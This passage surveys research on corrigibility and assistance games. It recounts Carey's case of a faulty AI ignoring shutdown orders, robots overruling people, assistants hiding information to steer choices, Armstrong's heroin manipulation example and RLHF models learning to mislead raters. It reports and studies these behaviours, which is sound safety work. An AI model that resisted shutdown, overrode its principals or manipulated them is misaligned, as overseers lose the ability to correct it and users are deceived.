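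Milli and colleagues proposed a test for whether a robot's model is missing something. The test uses a robot that always adopts whichever reward makes the human's orders most probable. This robot should almost always agree with the first order it receives, since it has no other evidence. The designers have it obey for a trial period and check how often it would have agreed with a first order. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. This robot's actions don't depend on the value of β it assumes, unlike those of the theoretically optimal robot. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are more reliable.

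*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate about whether this kind of disobedience is a feature or a bug. Carey argued that it is a bug in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In one of Carey's games, an AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value is correct. In 10% of games, a programmer's sign error makes the AI value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because both values it considers possible, 2 and 54, are higher than 1. It ignores a shutdown order for the same reason.

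In 5% of games, the AI is faulty and the risky action is bad, which lowers the average score by 2.5 points. Since no game can yield more than 2 points, the average is negative whatever strategy the human uses. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working AI will already have earned 1 point, and a faulty one will earn 0, for an average of 0.9.

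Even with hard-coded deference, a faulty AI may avoid situations in which the human can give the order. Carey still prefers hard-coding because it relies on one small module that programmers can check, whereas deference in an assistance game requires that the AI's entire model of what people might want contain no serious errors.

### Rational people the machine still overrules

A robot can be impossible to correct even when the human is almost perfectly rational. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot taking turns to build a shape out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The person wants a shape only two blocks high, so the next block has to go at the side. The robot assigns a higher probability to the person wanting an L three blocks high, for which the next block could go either at the side or on top.

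The person puts a block at the side. A robot using standard IRL assumes that someone who wanted the low shape would always do this, while someone who wanted the L would do it half the time. The move therefore doubles the odds of the low shape, so a starting probability of 30% rises to 46%. The L is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes it. If the person had put the block on top, that would have confirmed the L. When the robot initially gives the L a probability above two-thirds, no move by the person can stop it from building the L.

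Treating the move as a deliberate signal solves the problem. Someone who wanted the L could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side must mean the low shape. As in the paperclip game, this assumes that the person is teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot becomes easier to steer whether or not the assumption is accurate.

Missing information can have the same effect as irrationality. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) models a human and an AI that each see things the other can't. It finds that an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown, even when both play optimally. For example, the human may veto a good action because they haven't seen test results that the AI has. In the calculation above, ε counts wrong decisions whatever their cause. Letting the two communicate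 never makes them worse off, but the paper shows that a limited channel can make the AI defer less often.

*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a machine in an assistance game will shut down when it should. One is that the machine knows everything the human has observed. Another is that the human never asks for a shutdown that isn't needed, which assumes people are reliable in the decision that matters most for safety.

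### Uncertainty and forced choices

Benavoli and colleagues rebuilt the off-switch game in 2025 with a more realistic kind of error. An earlier reworking, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), had modelled an irrational human as someone who picks the worst option, which they consider unrealistic. In their version, the person's mistakes follow much the same pattern as in the Boltzmann model. The robot first learns from a set of the person's choices, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer:

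| | Robot is certain what the person wants | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person is rational | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
| Person makes mistakes | Deferring is never best | Depends on the amount of error and uncertainty |

If answering the robot's question lowers the person's utility at all, the tie in the first cell disappears, and a robot that is certain of the person's preferences won't defer even to a rational person. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to keep a supervisory role shouldn't count the robot's questions as a loss of utility.

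The right-hand column requires a robot that represents its own uncertainty, but many machine learning systems produce only a single best estimate. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a robot with a single best estimate never deferred. Three robots that approximated their uncertainty in different ways did defer and made similar decisions, so a rough approximation may be enough.

A rational person with incomplete preferences can end up in the bottom row. Benavoli and colleagues model a forced choice between incomparable options with a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose the law student's weight on fulfilment averages 0.45 and typically varies by 0.1 when she chooses between law and music. With the ratings used earlier, law comes out ahead by 0.6 on average, but the difference typically varies by about 1.2, so she picks law only 69% of the time. To a robot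 that assumes a single reward function, she seems to choose wrongly the other 31% of the time. These apparent errors occur only where her values conflict, so if two legal jobs differ only in pay, she always takes the better-paid one.

If the robot is also certain of her average weight, it will put her in law without waiting for her approval. Benavoli and colleagues attribute this to the way developers collect preference data, which usually forces people to pick one of two answers. If she can say that neither career is better, and the robot represents her values with more than one function, no alternative is better than deferring to her. This doesn't rule out acting at once, which may score as well as deferring, or better, on at least one function. In practice, Benavoli and colleagues expect the robot to defer more often, because several functions are harder to learn than one and this leaves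 it more uncertain.

For shutdown commands, they add a rule instead of relying on uncertainty alone. The robot ranks its options first by whether they obey the command, and uses the value of its tasks only to break ties. It then has to obey however irrational it thinks the person is. A designer could instead give the robot a bonus for obeying, but if the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth 10, eleven unfinished tasks would outweigh it. Their game lasts only one round, though, so it doesn't include Carey's case of a robot that avoids the person who might give the command. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, adding a set of built-in utilities to a version of Garber and colleagues' game. Its definitions include a check that the off switch still works.

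### Withholding information to improve decisions

A machine can leave a decision to a person and still influence it by controlling what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that an assistant may have reasons to hide information even when it has exactly the same goals as the person. One reason is that the person is irrational. Another is that the assistant may have information it can't communicate directly, such as which software versions will work, and so hide the incompatible ones from a list. It may also change what the person sees to learn what they prefer. The last two reasons disappear if the assistant and the person can communicate freely.

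In their example, someone has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which setting is better. A perfectly rational person would choose correctly with either. For a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1, the results differ:

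| What the person reads | Apparent gain from the better setting | Chance of choosing it | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Manual | 1 or 7 | 73.1% or 99.9% | 3.86 |

Because the summary doesn't show when the choice hardly matters, the person always chooses carefully. Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that people are more likely to misread a long manual, but the Boltzmann formula doesn't include length. The gain comes entirely from the assumption that people choose more carefully when more is at stake.

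The assistant also needs an accurate estimate of β to choose well. At β = 0.5, the manual gives an average reward of 3.71 and the summary gives 3.52, so an assistant that overestimates this person's rationality will withhold details that would have helped. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every value of β, there is a game in which the assistant has a reason to withhold information.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing between five products. The person could see one attribute of each product, and the assistant could see the other attribute of two of them. The assistant could hide any of the products. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect making the choice itself. As the person became more rational, hiding so many products did more harm, because it kept the person from using what they knew. Emmons and colleagues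 call hiding products interference, not deception, because a person who knows how the assistant behaves can still form accurate beliefs. Most users wouldn't know how it behaves, and the researchers suggest telling users when interference happens and letting them turn it off.

### Whether a machine would create the values it learns

Armstrong raised a more serious worry, that a machine that assumes people are rational, and can predict and influence what they do, could manipulate them into confirming whichever values are easiest to satisfy. In his example, the machine forcibly gives someone heroin, and the person then asks for more. Because the machine assumes the person is rational, it treats the request as proof that they want heroin, which is easy to supply.

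Christiano replied that a coherent Bayesian machine would have no motive to do this. Designers would model a person's values as fixed before the machine does anything, and the person's words as evidence of those values. If the machine thinks that nothing it does can affect what people say, it won't try to influence what they say. If it knows that heroin makes people ask for more, it won't treat the request as evidence of their values. Christiano couldn't construct an intermediate case in which a Bayesian machine would manipulate people for this reason.

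Another participant in the discussion gave a numerical example. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 40% chance that the person likes heroin. Taking heroin is worth 5 points to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't. The machine also believes that people report their liking correctly 80% of the time, whether or not they have taken the drug. Giving the drug has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, so the machine doesn't give it. If the person said they liked heroin, the machine would raise its estimate from 40% to 73%, but it expects to hear that only 44% of the time. If the person said they didn't, the estimate would fall to 14%. These outcomes average to 40%, so the machine can't expect to gain by trying to influence what it learns.

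The result changes if the machine has two conflicting models. Suppose one correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will ask for more, while the other still treats the request as 80% reliable. The machine now expects to end up 73% sure that the person likes heroin, so it values giving the drug at about +2.3 and gives it. Christiano considered this design unusual.

Armstrong answered that a single model could produce the same harm. The machine could suppose that the person has always had a fixed preference for heroin *if someone forces it on them*. This explains everything the person does, treats them as perfectly rational and fixes their values before the machine acts, as Christiano required. Christiano thought a machine that reaches this conclusion has a bad model of people, which is a more direct objection to IRL than a claim about motives. He seems to be right that a coherent machine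 has no motive to corrupt its own evidence, but the person in Armstrong's example still gets the heroin because the machine has misunderstood them.

A later formal version, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, considers someone who pursues one reward normally and another after the machine manipulates them. The machine could treat the two as a single compound reward that the person knew all along. In theory the machine is then only learning that reward, but in practice its first action selects which of the two the person will pursue. The person's behaviour doesn't reveal the scale of either reward, so the machine can't use it to compare them. Whether the machine manipulates the person may therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of scale in its initial beliefs.

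Training on human feedback can create something close to the two conflicting models. The reward model treats raters' choices as nearly reliable evidence, while the language model can learn by trial and error which answers sway the raters. Emmons and colleagues cite experiments in which this kind of training taught language models to mislead people.

### Deference after the machine has learned

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Alex Turner, a researcher who spent two summers at Russell's research centre, raised a similar concern in a review of *Human Compatible*. A machine might work out how a person would act in every situation, infer their values from that, and then have no reason to accept correction.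 In the worked example, a robot that goes from 60% to 99% confidence by watching people reduces the human error it will tolerate from 40% to 1%.

This would be harmless if the machine had become confident of the right values. Turner's broader objection is that it has to get several components right enough, including its model of people's mistakes and beliefs. Otherwise it can become confident of the wrong values, as with the driver whose six-minute misjudgement misleads a machine about the view. That machine concludes that the coast road is better by five points. Suppose it becomes 99.9% sure of this, and thinks that otherwise the coast road is worse by five. One evening, the driver learns the true times and asks for the motorway. With β = 1, the machine expects the driver to choose the worse road by mistake only 0.7% of the time when the difference is this large. But it is so sure about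 the driver's values that such a mistake still seems about seven times as likely as an error in its own beliefs, and it takes the coast road.

Russell's partial answer is to ensure that the true reward is always among those the machine considers, for example by letting it add features it didn't know about. That would help the coffee robot, but not this driver. The machine had already considered the driver's true reward and ruled it out because it had the wrong planner.

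Turner finds a different design more robust. The machine would predict how a person would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then take the action with the highest predicted rating. Turner argues that errors in those predictions would be unlikely to make the machine act against people, because it doesn't maximise a reward inferred from their behaviour. The machine would still need to predict people's judgements accurately, and those judgements could be wrong even after long consideration.
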